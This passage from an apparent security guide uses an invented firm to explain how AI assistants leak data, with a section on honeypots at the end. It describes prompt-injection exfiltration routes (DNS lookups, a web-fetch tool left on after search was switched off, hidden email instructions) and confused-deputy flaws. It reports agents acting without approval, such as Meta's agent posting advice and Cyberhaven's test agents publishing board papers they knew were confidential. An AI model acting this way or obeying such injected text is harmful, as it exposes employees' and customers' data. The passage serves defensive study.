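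Zenity found the third, called SalesBleed, and reported it to Salesforce in June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, explains that SalesBleed bypassed the control on web addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Before a computer contacts a website, it looks up the site's name in this directory, and the request eventually reaches a server chosen by the name's owner. An attacker who owns a domain can therefore receive data in a name that a computer looks up, even if the computer never opens the site. In its instructions to the assistant, Zenity requested company names and deal sizes, but it could have requested anything the assistant's query tool could reach. Salesforce completed its fix on 18 August.

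Each of the three fixes made the next attack harder to construct. But a stranger can still write an entry in the customer database, and an assistant with access to the rest of the database will still read it. Instead of relying on finding every route by which data could leak, a business could have new leads sorted by a separate assistant that has no access to existing customers' data.

### A switch that left an exit open

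Companies can also wrongly believe that they have blocked a route by which data can leave. Rovo is an assistant from the software company Atlassian. It works across Jira, which companies use to track tasks and support requests, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes a user who uploads a guide found online and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Hidden text in the guide leads Rovo to collect tickets and documents and to open a web address that includes their contents.

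Administrators can turn off web search for their whole organisation, but PromptArmor found that this did not stop Rovo from contacting outside websites. The setting disabled the search but left in place the tool for opening search results. The attack used that tool, so it worked just as well with web search off. A user who returned to the chat later saw the suggested changes to the tickets and no trace of the theft.

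PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian acknowledged the report and opened a case, but it had sent nothing further when PromptArmor published on 5 August, and Rovo was still vulnerable. The evidence is a little weaker than in the Microsoft and Salesforce cases, where the vendors confirmed the flaws by fixing them. Atlassian did fix a related flaw in July, which another security company, Varonis, had found. A link could load an attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat box, so that one click made Rovo carry them out with the user's permissions. The Hacker News (2026) notes that customers can't install a patch for either problem, and their main protection against hidden text in files is to limit which groups and applications may use Rovo.

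Attackers can also put instructions in support requests, which matter more to a company like Pellworth than a guide from the internet. Willison describes an earlier demonstration by Cato Networks that used a different Atlassian product, which connects outside AI models to Atlassian's software. The attacker submitted a support ticket containing instructions. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the model followed the instructions with the employee's permissions and put the stolen data in the ticket, where the attacker could read it. No filter on web addresses would have helped, because the data reached the attacker as an ordinary reply within the support system.

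### Demonstrations and real thefts

All the cases in this section are researchers' demonstrations, and the published accounts name no victim of a theft, though headlines sometimes suggest otherwise. Despite its title, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, describes ShareLeak and PipeLeak as vulnerabilities that Capsule found and the vendors patched. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reports that Microsoft assessed ShareLeak as "Not Exploited".

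The Instagram takeovers, by contrast, had thousands of real victims. Those attackers could see at once whether their request had worked. An indirect injection takes more preparation, and the attacker may wait weeks for somebody to ask the right question. Criminals with easier methods may not have bothered with it so far. That may be changing, since Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reports that criminals are developing tools for it. They would also have plenty of targets, because the attacks in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test of AI models on realistic office tasks, succeeded against leading models from every provider.

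Thefts may also have happened without anyone noticing. EchoLeak's email asked Copilot not to mention it, and Rovo's chat looked normal afterwards. An attack called ShadowLeak used a hidden instruction in an email to make ChatGPT's research assistant search a user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out, the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. This too was a demonstration with no known victims, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

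The vendor can check for attacks more easily than its customers can. Once Aim had explained EchoLeak, Microsoft could in principle search its own servers for image requests that went through the Teams preview service to unfamiliar addresses. Its statement that it knew of no attacks on customers is therefore stronger evidence than a customer's impression that nothing had gone wrong. The same search would not reveal a theft that used a route nobody had yet reported.

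## How do internal assistants show employees what they should not see?

An internal assistant can disclose confidential information without an attacker. An employee might ask an ordinary question and get an answer that includes a colleague's salary or a plan meant only for the directors. These leaks usually result from how the company has set up its files and accounts, so a model that resisted every malicious instruction could still produce them.

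### Files that were already open

Suppose that in 2022, when sales were falling, Pellworth's HR manager drew up a list of jobs to cut and saved it in a folder she thought only HR could open. In fact, all 900 employees could. Pellworth dropped the plan, the folder had a dull name, and nobody outside HR looked inside. Four years later, a warehouse supervisor asks the new assistant whether Pellworth plans to change the night shift. The best match in the assistant's search is the part of the list that names six night-shift workers.

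The assistant searched with the supervisor's own permissions, which covered the file. He could have opened it at any time in those four years if he had known where to look. Security specialists call it oversharing when more people can open a file than need it. A keyword search might also have found the list, but only if someone guessed its wording, and the supervisor wasn't looking for redundancies.

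Companies can expose sensitive data to their employees without an AI assistant. In June 2026, Meta paused a programme that tracked its employees after it had let the whole company see sensitive data (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). An assistant makes such mistakes more serious, because employees no longer have to find the data themselves.

Almost every company has some overshared files. CPABC's *Proactive Steps Needed to Mitigate AI's Impact on Data Security* reports that 99% of the 1,000 organisations studied by the data security company Varonis in 2025 had sensitive data "dangerously exposed to AI tools". That figure counts data an AI tool could reach, whether or not anybody saw it. ShareGate, which sells software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed more than 850 IT and security leaders about actual incidents. Lagonsin (2026), in *ShareGate survey says AI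 exposed data at 29% of firms*, reports that 93% of the respondents were confident that their governance of Microsoft 365 could support AI responsibly.

A company can prevent this by correcting permissions before it switches the assistant on, but it first has to know which files are sensitive. Fortune (2026) reports that only 39% of companies in a global survey of 3,120 security and IT professionals could fully classify their data. Pellworth's HR manager would have listed the redundancy file as confidential if asked, but she had no reason to think its folder was open.

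### An assistant with more access than its user

The term confused deputy comes from a story in Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) about Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Lecture slides from Aarhus University (2023) explain that this directory also contained the billing file, so a customer who knew the file's name could give it as the place for the debugging output. The compiler would then write to the billing file, even though the customer had no permission to change it.

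The same mistake can occur when an internal assistant reads data rather than writes it. Suppose Pellworth had run the assistant's searches under one account that could open every file, and had used the system prompt to tell the model not to discuss HR documents with anyone outside HR. Correcting the folder's permissions would not have helped the night-shift workers, because the shared account could still have opened their file. As with the postcode check in the customer chat, the protection would have depended entirely on the model following its instructions.

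The security company Quarkslab attributes such leaks to tools that carry out the model's requests without checking them, not to the system prompt. To prevent a leak, Pellworth's search tool itself would have to check what the supervisor is allowed to open.

Software that makes this check can still apply the wrong permissions. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes a business AI platform that was supposed to confine each user to a particular workspace. When the software failed to link a session to its workspace, it used a general login instead, and later requests reached material outside the workspace. Another part of the platform wrongly reported that the link had succeeded, so users had no reason to suspect a problem. The engineers corrected the fallback by making the request fail if the link failed. No attacker was involved, and Tallam attributes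 the errors to ordinary decisions by competent engineers.

### Two assistants in Slack

Beede's *Confused Deputies in Slack*, presented in 2026 at DEF CON 34, a large hacker conference, reports several of these weaknesses in working assistants. It describes a month of red-teaming (attacking a system with its owner's permission) against two assistants that employees used through the workplace chat service Slack. Saturday helped with IT and security, and DevBot helped software developers. Such assistants connect to services like email, GitHub (where developers store code) and the video-meeting service Zoom.

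Both assistants were confused deputies, because some actions ran under service accounts with more permissions than the employee who had asked. They also leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data when several people wrote in the same Slack thread, which Beede calls context confusion. A shared thread makes permissions harder to apply, because people other than the one who asked also read the answer. If a Pellworth director asked about her own email in a thread with six colleagues, the assistant would be correct to search under her permissions, but its reply would still show her email to all six.

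Another flaw let the assistant keep its access to GitHub after the user had explicitly disconnected the two. Employees can connect an assistant to GitHub through OAuth, a standard that lets one service use another on a person's behalf without having their password. An employee who noticed a problem and cut the connection would have wrongly believed that the data was safe.

The testers had to manipulate the assistants to get the remaining findings. Prompt injection led to misuse of tools and revealed part of a service account's credentials, which could help an attacker use that account without the assistant. The testers also got an assistant to post a phishing message in a Slack channel that all staff could read. Employees would probably trust it more than an email from a stranger because it came from the company's own assistant.

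Beede's abstract doesn't name the company or give success rates. Two assistants are too few to show how common these flaws are elsewhere, but both were in everyday use, so the findings are better evidence about real deployments than a test on a replica would be.

### A salary that nobody looked up

An assistant can also disclose information that isn't in any of the files it opens. Suppose the head of Pellworth's warehouse wants to recruit a photographer for a new project and asks the assistant what one would cost. He can open other teams' budgets, because Pellworth's managers plan spending together, and he receives the staff newsletter, but he can't open the payroll.

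| File | Who can open it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Photography team's budget | All managers | Total salaries: £17,400 in March, £19,275 in April |
| Staff newsletter | All employees | Tom Ashby joined the photography team on 16 April |
| Payroll | HR and finance | Tom Ashby: £45,000 a year |

The team's salary bill rose by £1,875 in April. Tom worked 15 of the month's 30 days, so his full monthly pay is £3,750 and his annual salary is £45,000. The assistant can do this arithmetic and reply that a photographer costs about £45,000, based on Tom's recent appointment. By asking a reasonable question, the manager has learned a colleague's exact salary.

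The calculation assumes that nothing else changed. If £100 of April's increase had been a pay rise for another photographer, Tom's real salary would be £42,600. The assistant might still state the wrong figure confidently, and Tom could hardly correct it without revealing his real salary.

File permissions don't prevent this because each one controls only whether a particular person can open a particular file. The manager is rightly allowed to open the budget and the newsletter, and the payroll stays closed to them. Pellworth could hide the budget from managers, but then they couldn't plan. It could also leave starting dates out of the newsletter, but colleagues would still notice when Tom arrived.

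A rule against combining the two files would work here if somebody had thought of it in advance. But if Pellworth has 200,000 documents, there are about 20 billion pairs, and some disclosures need three documents or more. Tallam notes that the problem is older than AI, since statisticians and the keepers of classified files have long known that harmless facts can together reveal a secret. An assistant makes the problem harder because it may choose the documents itself, and the employee may not know which ones contributed to the answer. Tallam considers the problem unsolved in general.

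A filter that checks each answer before the employee sees it would catch some of these disclosures, such as a salary next to Tom's name. But the manager could ask for the budget on Monday and for recent starting dates on Thursday, then calculate the salary himself from two answers that don't contain it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, treats leaks that build up over several steps or sessions as a separate category from what somebody can infer from a single release. Leaks can also build up when assistants pass work to one another. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a mathematical analysis in which every assistant in a chain stays within its own limit on leakage, yet the chain as a whole leaks considerably more.

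*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested how well models recognise that harmless data can reveal private information when combined. Each of several assistants held a harmless table, such as one matching customer numbers to names and another matching customer numbers to purchases. An attacking model queried the assistants in turn to work out something private, such as that a named customer was monitoring himself for heart trouble. The 119 scenarios included harmless tasks that also required combining tables.

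| Instructions to the assistants | Sensitive queries refused | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step before answering | 31–39% for two of the three models | 64–76% |
| Also consider what the questioner could work out | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| Share the history of queries; any one assistant can refuse | 86–90% | 66–70% |

The ranges cover different models. Caution improved protection greatly, but it also blocked some useful work, because a harmless combination can look like a harmful one. Patil and colleagues gave the attacking model a correct plan for each scenario, so the results are close to the worst case for those assistants. A curious employee, without such a plan, would first have to realise that the budget and the newsletter were worth combining. But Pellworth's single assistant can search both files at once, without needing agreement from another assistant that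 holds a separate table.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026, an internal assistant at Meta contributed indirectly to a data exposure. According to The Information, a software engineer used an in-house AI agent (an assistant that can carry out a series of steps by itself) to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the advice, and staff gained access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see.

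The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the exposure lasted almost two hours and that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. A Meta spokesperson said that "no user data was mishandled". According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, a source told The Information that there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access. Engadget adds that Meta's internal report mentioned other, unspecified issues that contributed to the breach.

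The agent posted without approval, and several headlines called it rogue. Meta pointed out that the agent did nothing else and that a person could have given the same bad advice. The employee also knew that the advice came from a machine. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* notes that the post carried a label saying so.

Meta's defence is fair about the agent's direct role, but if the agent had waited for approval, the engineer could have spotted the error before anyone acted on it. The Verge similarly points out that a human might have tested the answer further before sharing it. Having a second person review any change that opens sensitive data to more staff might have prevented the exposure, whoever suggested the change. Limiting the agent's own access to data would not have prevented it, because an employee made the change that exposed the data.

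### BlackFog's survey of security leaders

These cases don't show how many companies have had such a leak. BlackFog, which sells software for controlling AI tools, commissioned a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers, half in Britain and half in the United States, at companies with more than 500 employees. It announced the main result on 4 November 2026 in a press release, McCague's *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools* (2026).

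Press reports describe a second figure, 77%, in two ways. Coker (2026), in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*, writes that 77% of the incidents involved a tool the company had approved. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, applies the figure to the organisations that had an incident. Mitchell's reading is probably right, because BlackFog's chief executive, quoted in the same article, also speaks of organisations. On that reading, about 145 of the about 188 respondents who reported an exposure said that an approved tool was involved, which is 36% of the whole sample.

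The survey is decent evidence that banning unapproved tools would not solve the problem. It doesn't show that approved tools are riskier, because employees may use them more. An organisation with ten incidents could also answer yes even if only one involved an approved tool.

"Exposure through AI tools" could cover both an assistant that shows a supervisor the redundancy list and an employee who pastes a customer's details into a chatbot. Many of the other questions concerned data that employees send to AI tools, so the second kind may account for much of the 47%. This kind of exposure is common. In a poll of 6,500 people in seven countries, 43% said they shared sensitive work information with AI tools, and 58% of AI users had received no training on the risks, according to ASIS International's *43 Percent of Workers Plug Sensitive Work Information into AI Tools*.

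The 47% also doesn't show how serious the exposures were or whether an unauthorised person read anything. BlackFog benefits from a high number, but the true one could be even higher, since only 48% of respondents could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools. ShareGate's 29% probably better reflects the leaks that internal assistants cause, because it comes from a survey about Microsoft 365, where an assistant such as Copilot works inside the company's own files. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between their figures is little help in judging either one.

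### Accident, curiosity and misuse

The supervisor who asked about the night shift saw the redundancy list by accident. Pellworth should restrict access to the folder, find out who else has seen the file and ask the supervisor to keep the names to himself. Punishing him would be unfair and unwise, because a company often learns about an overshared file from the person who finds it, and the next person to find one might not report it.

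Now suppose he tells a colleague, who spends a lunch break asking the assistant what each director earns. She is curious and knows the answers are none of her business, but she doesn't plan to use them. Pellworth should still correct the permissions first, since others will be just as curious. A clear rule and a conversation with her manager will probably be enough for a first offence, though telling others in the warehouse what the directors earn would be more serious.

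Deliberate misuse can involve information that the employee is entitled to see. A buyer who has accepted a job with a rival might ask the assistant for every supplier's prices and contract dates, and copy the answers to a personal account. She needs those prices for her work, so better file permissions would not stop her. Pellworth would have to suspend her access, preserve the records of what she asked and copied, and take legal advice.

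A single log entry is seldom enough to tell the three apart. A question about the cost of a photographer could come from a manager hiring one or from someone trying to find out Tom's salary. Repeated questions outside a person's job suggest curiosity or worse, and copying the answers out of the company is stronger evidence of misuse. Collecting that evidence means monitoring staff, which the law limits, so Pellworth should not start by assuming that an employee who saw a confidential file was trying to steal it.

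## How often do assistants disclose secrets when tested?

Surveys such as BlackFog's count only the leaks that companies notice. In a test, the tester plants the secret and can check whether the assistant disclosed it. The results are usually percentages, and they vary enormously, partly because the tests measure different abilities.

When a customer innocently asks Pellworth's chat assistant how much staff may discount a damaged pan, the assistant only has to recognise that the answer is confidential. When a stranger poses as Ana Brandt to get her address, it has to resist a manipulative user. When it reads the foundry's email, it has to resist hidden instructions. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another, so Pellworth should find out which of them a test measured before relying on the result.

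### Recognising what is confidential

In May 2025, Salesforce's research division published a test of this ability, *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025). It used two invented companies, one selling to businesses and the other to consumers, each with a Salesforce database of artificial records, more than 83,000 in all. An assistant could search the whole database and had 19 kinds of tasks, such as sending a support case to the right team or checking a quote against company rules. About two-thirds of the professionals who tried the databases found them realistic.

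The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 58% of the tasks at the consumer company when the request contained everything it needed (a single-turn task). In the multi-turn version, a second language model played the user and gave out the details bit by bit, so the assistant had to ask for them. The best score was 35%, again from Gemini 2.5 Pro, at the company that sells to businesses. Huang and colleagues read 20 of its failures and found that in nine it had not asked for all the information it needed.

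A separate set of 240 queries at each company asked for information the assistant should have refused to disclose. Some requested another customer's telephone number or order details, and others requested internal sales figures or company knowledge such as an unpublished pricing strategy. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether each reply was a refusal. With the ordinary system prompt, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of the queries, and several refused 0.4%, or one in 240.

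The researchers then used the system prompt to instruct the models to decline requests for sensitive information. The table shows the effect on five of the models in single-turn tasks at the company that sells to businesses. The last two columns cover ordinary customer-facing work, such as answering questions using the company's help articles.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary prompt | Refusals, added instructions | Tasks completed, ordinary prompt | Tasks completed, added instructions |
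|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 62.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1% | 37.5% | 18.1% | 17.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.4% | 24.2% | 38.8% | 33.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 1.7% | 20.6% | 22.5% |

Instructing the models to protect confidential information seems to have reduced their performance only a little on average, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the loss is clear. Across all nine models, the average share of tasks completed fell from 15.5% to 14.7% in single-turn work and from 20.1% to 17.6% in conversations, though a few models lost much more. The bigger problem is that, even with the instructions, eight of the nine models answered most of the queries they should have refused, and refusal rates mostly fell further in longer conversations.

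The near-zero scores under the ordinary prompt are a slightly harsh measure of the models, because that prompt had no rule about confidentiality. Some of the internal figures they should have withheld from customers were also of the same kind they had to produce in other tasks. A new clerk might not know that the criteria for choosing sales leads are secret. But the models also disclosed the kind of information that even a new clerk would be unlikely to give out, such as another customer's telephone number.

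These 2025 results cover models released in 2024 and early 2025. Current models are far more capable and would almost certainly complete more of the tasks, but that would not show that they are more discreet. The best evidence on discretion comes from a different test.

### Cyberhaven's publishing test

In November 2026, the data security company Cyberhaven published the results of a test that gave five AI models the same marketing task. Each model had to write and publish a report on six months of product performance, using internal documents that included confidential board papers and customer data. Nobody attacked the models. According to Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026), confidential information became public in 87 of 100 runs.

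A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安研究曝 AI Agent 執勤漏洞 近九成測試恐洩露機密* (2026), lists the models as DeepSeek, Claude, Kimi K3, Qwen and GPT-6.1, and reports that they leaked even though their prompts explicitly asked for confidentiality. DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and Qwen, the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaked in 57 of 60 runs and published entire confidential files in 16 of those. The other 30 leaks must therefore have come from the 40 runs of Claude and GPT-6.1. Their leak rate of 75% is lower than the open-weight models' 95%, but still too high for any company to let them publish unsupervised.

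The agents often recognised during the task that the material was confidential, and published it anyway. A company therefore can't rely on a model's ability to label documents correctly to prevent leaks. Pellworth's assistant, for example, could write "board papers, confidential" in its notes and then quote the papers in a press release. This failure differs from the one in Salesforce's test, where the models hardly ever showed any sign of recognising a secret.

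Asking for approval didn't help much either. Cyberhaven had programmed the simulated user to tell the agents to use their own judgement, whereas a real manager might have said no. But in 69 of the 87 leaks, the information became public without the agent raising the relevant material with the user, and in 54, the agent published before the user had replied at all. A stricter manager would have made no difference in most of these cases.

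Cyberhaven sells software that monitors AI agents and restricts what they do with data, so it has a commercial interest in a high figure. It did not include that product in the test. People reviewed only 29 of the runs, but they confirmed in all 29 that confidential information had become public, and agreed with the automated classification in 26, so the leaks themselves are probably real. The test consisted of a single task that combined a collection of secrets with an instruction to publish, so the 87% is not a rate for office work in general. Most of what Pellworth's staff ask for stays inside the company. The figure is a good estimate of how often secrets leak when an assistant can both read them and publish, with only its instructions to keep them out of what it publishes.

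Other researchers have also tested assistants without an attacker. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, argue that earlier research focused on theft and neglected leaks that follow from harmless requests. Their test, a joint project of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, checks whether the agent completes a multi-step task correctly and whether it leaks anything sensitive on the way. Scoring both is sensible because an assistant that refuses every request leaks nothing but also completes no tasks. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) gives customer service and human resources as typical uses.

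In May 2026, LeadDev reported on a study of company assistants that draw on sources ranging from Slack messages to board transcripts. The study found that more capable models leaked more, and the most capable disclosed inappropriate information in up to 51% of cases. This is plausible because a better model finds more of the relevant material and fits more of it into the answer. In Cyberhaven's results, closed models leaked less than open-weight ones, but the two groups differ in more than capability, so the results don't show whether capability explains the difference.

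### Resisting a manipulative user

The Instagram takeovers were poor evidence of how easily people can persuade a language model. Developers test persuasion more directly. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, or all but one in 10,000 (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*).

This figure is less reassuring for Pellworth than it seems, because OpenAI tested whether models put the operator's rules above anything a user types. A stranger who claims to be Ana and supplies her postcode isn't trying to override a rule, so a model could pass OpenAI's test perfectly and still give that stranger Ana's address.

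More relevantly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify "somewhat more readily" than Claude Opus 5. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Opus 5 in July. Such claims include "I'm her husband and she asked me to sort this out" and the forged approval for Pellworth's stand mixer. Yet Fable 5.1 was also Anthropic's most robust model to date on an outside test of resistance to hidden instructions, which strangers can place in documents.

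Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a similar pattern three weeks later. The model performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every test of prompt injection, but it refused malicious requests from its own user less often than the other models compared. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it applies in its products, so customers may see fewer failures.

TechRepublic's *‘Agents of Chaos’* describes a study in which researchers from Northeastern, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and other institutions gave AI agents the kind of access that companies give theirs. The agents leaked data and were easy to manipulate. Open-ended exercises like this are good for finding new ways for an assistant to fail, but measuring a disclosure rate requires a fixed set of attempts, which most tests of hidden instructions provide.

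### Resisting hidden instructions

AgentDojo, which researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs released in 2024, is a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for hidden instructions. It has 97 ordinary tasks in settings such as an office inbox, a bank account and a travel booking, and 629 test cases that combine such a task with an attacker's instruction planted in the material the assistant reads. AgentDojo records whether the assistant finishes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's instruction. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it carries out that instruction.

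A low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were old. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute reported that a team had written new attacks for AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on a Claude model of the time. The strongest new attack worked in 81% of cases, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack on the same model. When interpreting any reported rate, it therefore helps to know how many attempts the attacker had and whether they could adapt the attack to the model.

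In 2025, the security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack 22 AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and over 60,000 succeeded, roughly 3%. Gray Swan turned the results into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. On this benchmark, about 18% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 0.1% against Claude Mythos Preview, which was released two months later, in April 2026. After 100 attempts, the rate for Mythos Preview was still close to zero, according to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results.

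That is a large improvement in two months. But the rates in Anthropic's system cards also depend heavily on what the assistant is doing. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment but did much worse when it operated a computer through the screen, as a person does. For the next models, the table uses figures from Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The figure for GPT-6 Sol comes from the 97.13% robustness to indirect injection that OpenAI reported, which is the counterpart of the 99.99% above.

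| Model | What the developer reported on | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
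| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test of hidden instructions | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Using a web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of indirect injection | Not comparable | 2.87% |

The rows are hard to compare, but the trend within a single test is clearly downward. Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model, scored 5.5% on the test where Opus 5 scored 2.0%, and 2.09% on the test where Fable 5 scored 0.41%.

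Finding no successful attacks in 129 web browsing scenarios doesn't establish that Opus 5 has solved the problem, as The Decoder's headline suggested it may have. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser might face, a true success rate of 2.3% would still produce no successes one time in twenty. Real attacks aren't a random sample either, because attackers look for cases the developer missed.

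Tests by outsiders tend to give higher figures. PromptArmor published its FrontierBreach benchmark in November 2026. It takes long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and adds attacks modelled on those that PromptArmor has found in real products. The attacker's aim might be to steal data, install ransomware or make an unauthorised change. These are some of the results, with five attempts per test:

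| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 22.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% |

Opus 5 scored 10% in PromptArmor's benchmark with five attempts and 2% in Gray Swan's test with 15. PromptArmor sells AI security services and advertises the benchmark's ability to defeat leading models, so it had an incentive to choose attacks that work. Its figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often an average attack succeeds, but a better guide to what a capable attacker can achieve, since a capable attacker would also choose attacks that work.

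Disclosure rates vary widely between models, so a company that uses an older or cheaper model for customer chats could face several times the risk that headlines about the newest models suggest. Upgrading doesn't always help. Kimi K3.1 Pro did considerably worse than Kimi K3, by more than the margin of error.

All of these tests concern models, but companies deploy models together with tools, permissions and safeguards. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) reports on a review of 100 agents in actual use, which found that only 11% could withstand a single hostile document. Coding agents and agents that operate a computer were the most exposed. This figure is compatible with an attack success rate of a few per cent, because it measures the share of agents that resisted rather than the share of attempts that succeeded. An agent that resists 97 out of 100 hostile documents still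 fails if the reviewers happen to use one of the other three. The agents presumably also ran on a mixture of older and newer models.

### What a rate of 0.5% means

Suppose a hidden instruction has a 0.5% chance of working on Pellworth's internal assistant. An attacker who sends one email will almost certainly fail. But the attacker can send 200 emails and needs only one to succeed. Each email has a 99.5% chance of failing. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of another, the chance that all 200 fail is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is

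1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This assumes that the assistant reads all 200 emails, which may take a while. In a chat window, the attacker can make 200 attempts in an afternoon.

The assumption of independence is more doubtful. If each attempt against Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 86% of the time, and at least one of 200 almost certainly would. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Apparently, nearly every attempt failed in some scenarios, while in others one succeeded quickly, a difference the average doesn't show.

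The same could be true of a 0.5% rate. In each row of the table, the attacker has a 0.5% chance of success on the first attempt and makes 200 attempts on one company.

| How the attempts behave | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has an independent 0.5% chance | 63% |
| In 1% of companies, each attempt has a 50% chance; in the rest, none can work | 1% |
| The attacker learns, and the chance rises to 2% after 100 failures | 92% |

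Pellworth would much prefer the second row, but the model's developer would have less reason to. If 1,000 companies each faced 200 attempts, the first two rows would both produce about 1,000 successful attacks. In the first row, about 630 companies would be affected, most of them once or twice. In the second, about ten companies would suffer 100 successful attacks each. Pellworth can't learn from a benchmark average whether it is one of those ten.

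The third row is closer to how people attack, because someone who gets a refusal changes the wording. The competition and the AgentDojo results both show that persistence and adaptation can succeed. Attackers learn faster when they can see more of what happens. A person in Pellworth's chat window reads every refusal, while the rival who posed as a foundry learns nothing until some prices arrive.

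An attacker can avoid that limitation by practising on a copy of the assistant. Zenity built a replica of McKinsey's assistant, and a criminal could do the same with Pellworth's, using the same model and a guess at the system prompt. The 199 failures would then happen on the attacker's computer, and Pellworth would receive only the email that had worked in practice runs. An alarm that depends on repeated failures would miss that email. A honeytoken raises an alarm the first time it is used, but only if the attack touches it.

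## How does a honeypot for an AI assistant work?

Because no genuine request leads to a honeypot, the program that monitors it can be simple. If Pellworth adds a fictitious customer's order to its database, the monitor only has to check lookups for that order number, without assessing whether they are suspicious. Most of the design work goes into placing the honeypot where misuse will lead to it and ordinary work will not.

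### From decoy computers to canary words

Traditionally, a honeypot was a computer with no real use, so anyone who connected to it was probably an intruder. Lance Spitzner argued in an article for Symantec (2003) that a decoy could also be a piece of data. He called it a honeytoken, a word that Augusto Paes de Barros had coined on a mailing list that year. In Spitzner's main example, hundreds of hospital employees can open patient records, and the hospital struggles to keep track of who may see which. It adds a fake record for a patient named John F. Kennedy. No employee needs this record for work, so anyone who opens it is probably snooping.

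Spitzner also suggested planting a fake email to the chief financial officer with a login for a financial system that is really a honeypot. If each executive's mailbox contains a different password, the password an intruder tries also shows whose email they read.

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposes hiding each account's real password among 19 decoys. Websites store passwords in scrambled form, but a thief who steals the file can often work out the originals. With the decoys in place, a thief who unscrambles all 20 passwords still has to choose one, and a wrong choice sets off an alarm at login. If the decoys are perfectly realistic, the thief has a 5% chance of choosing correctly. A separate computer stores only the position of the real password in each list, so stealing the password file doesn't reveal which passwords are decoys.

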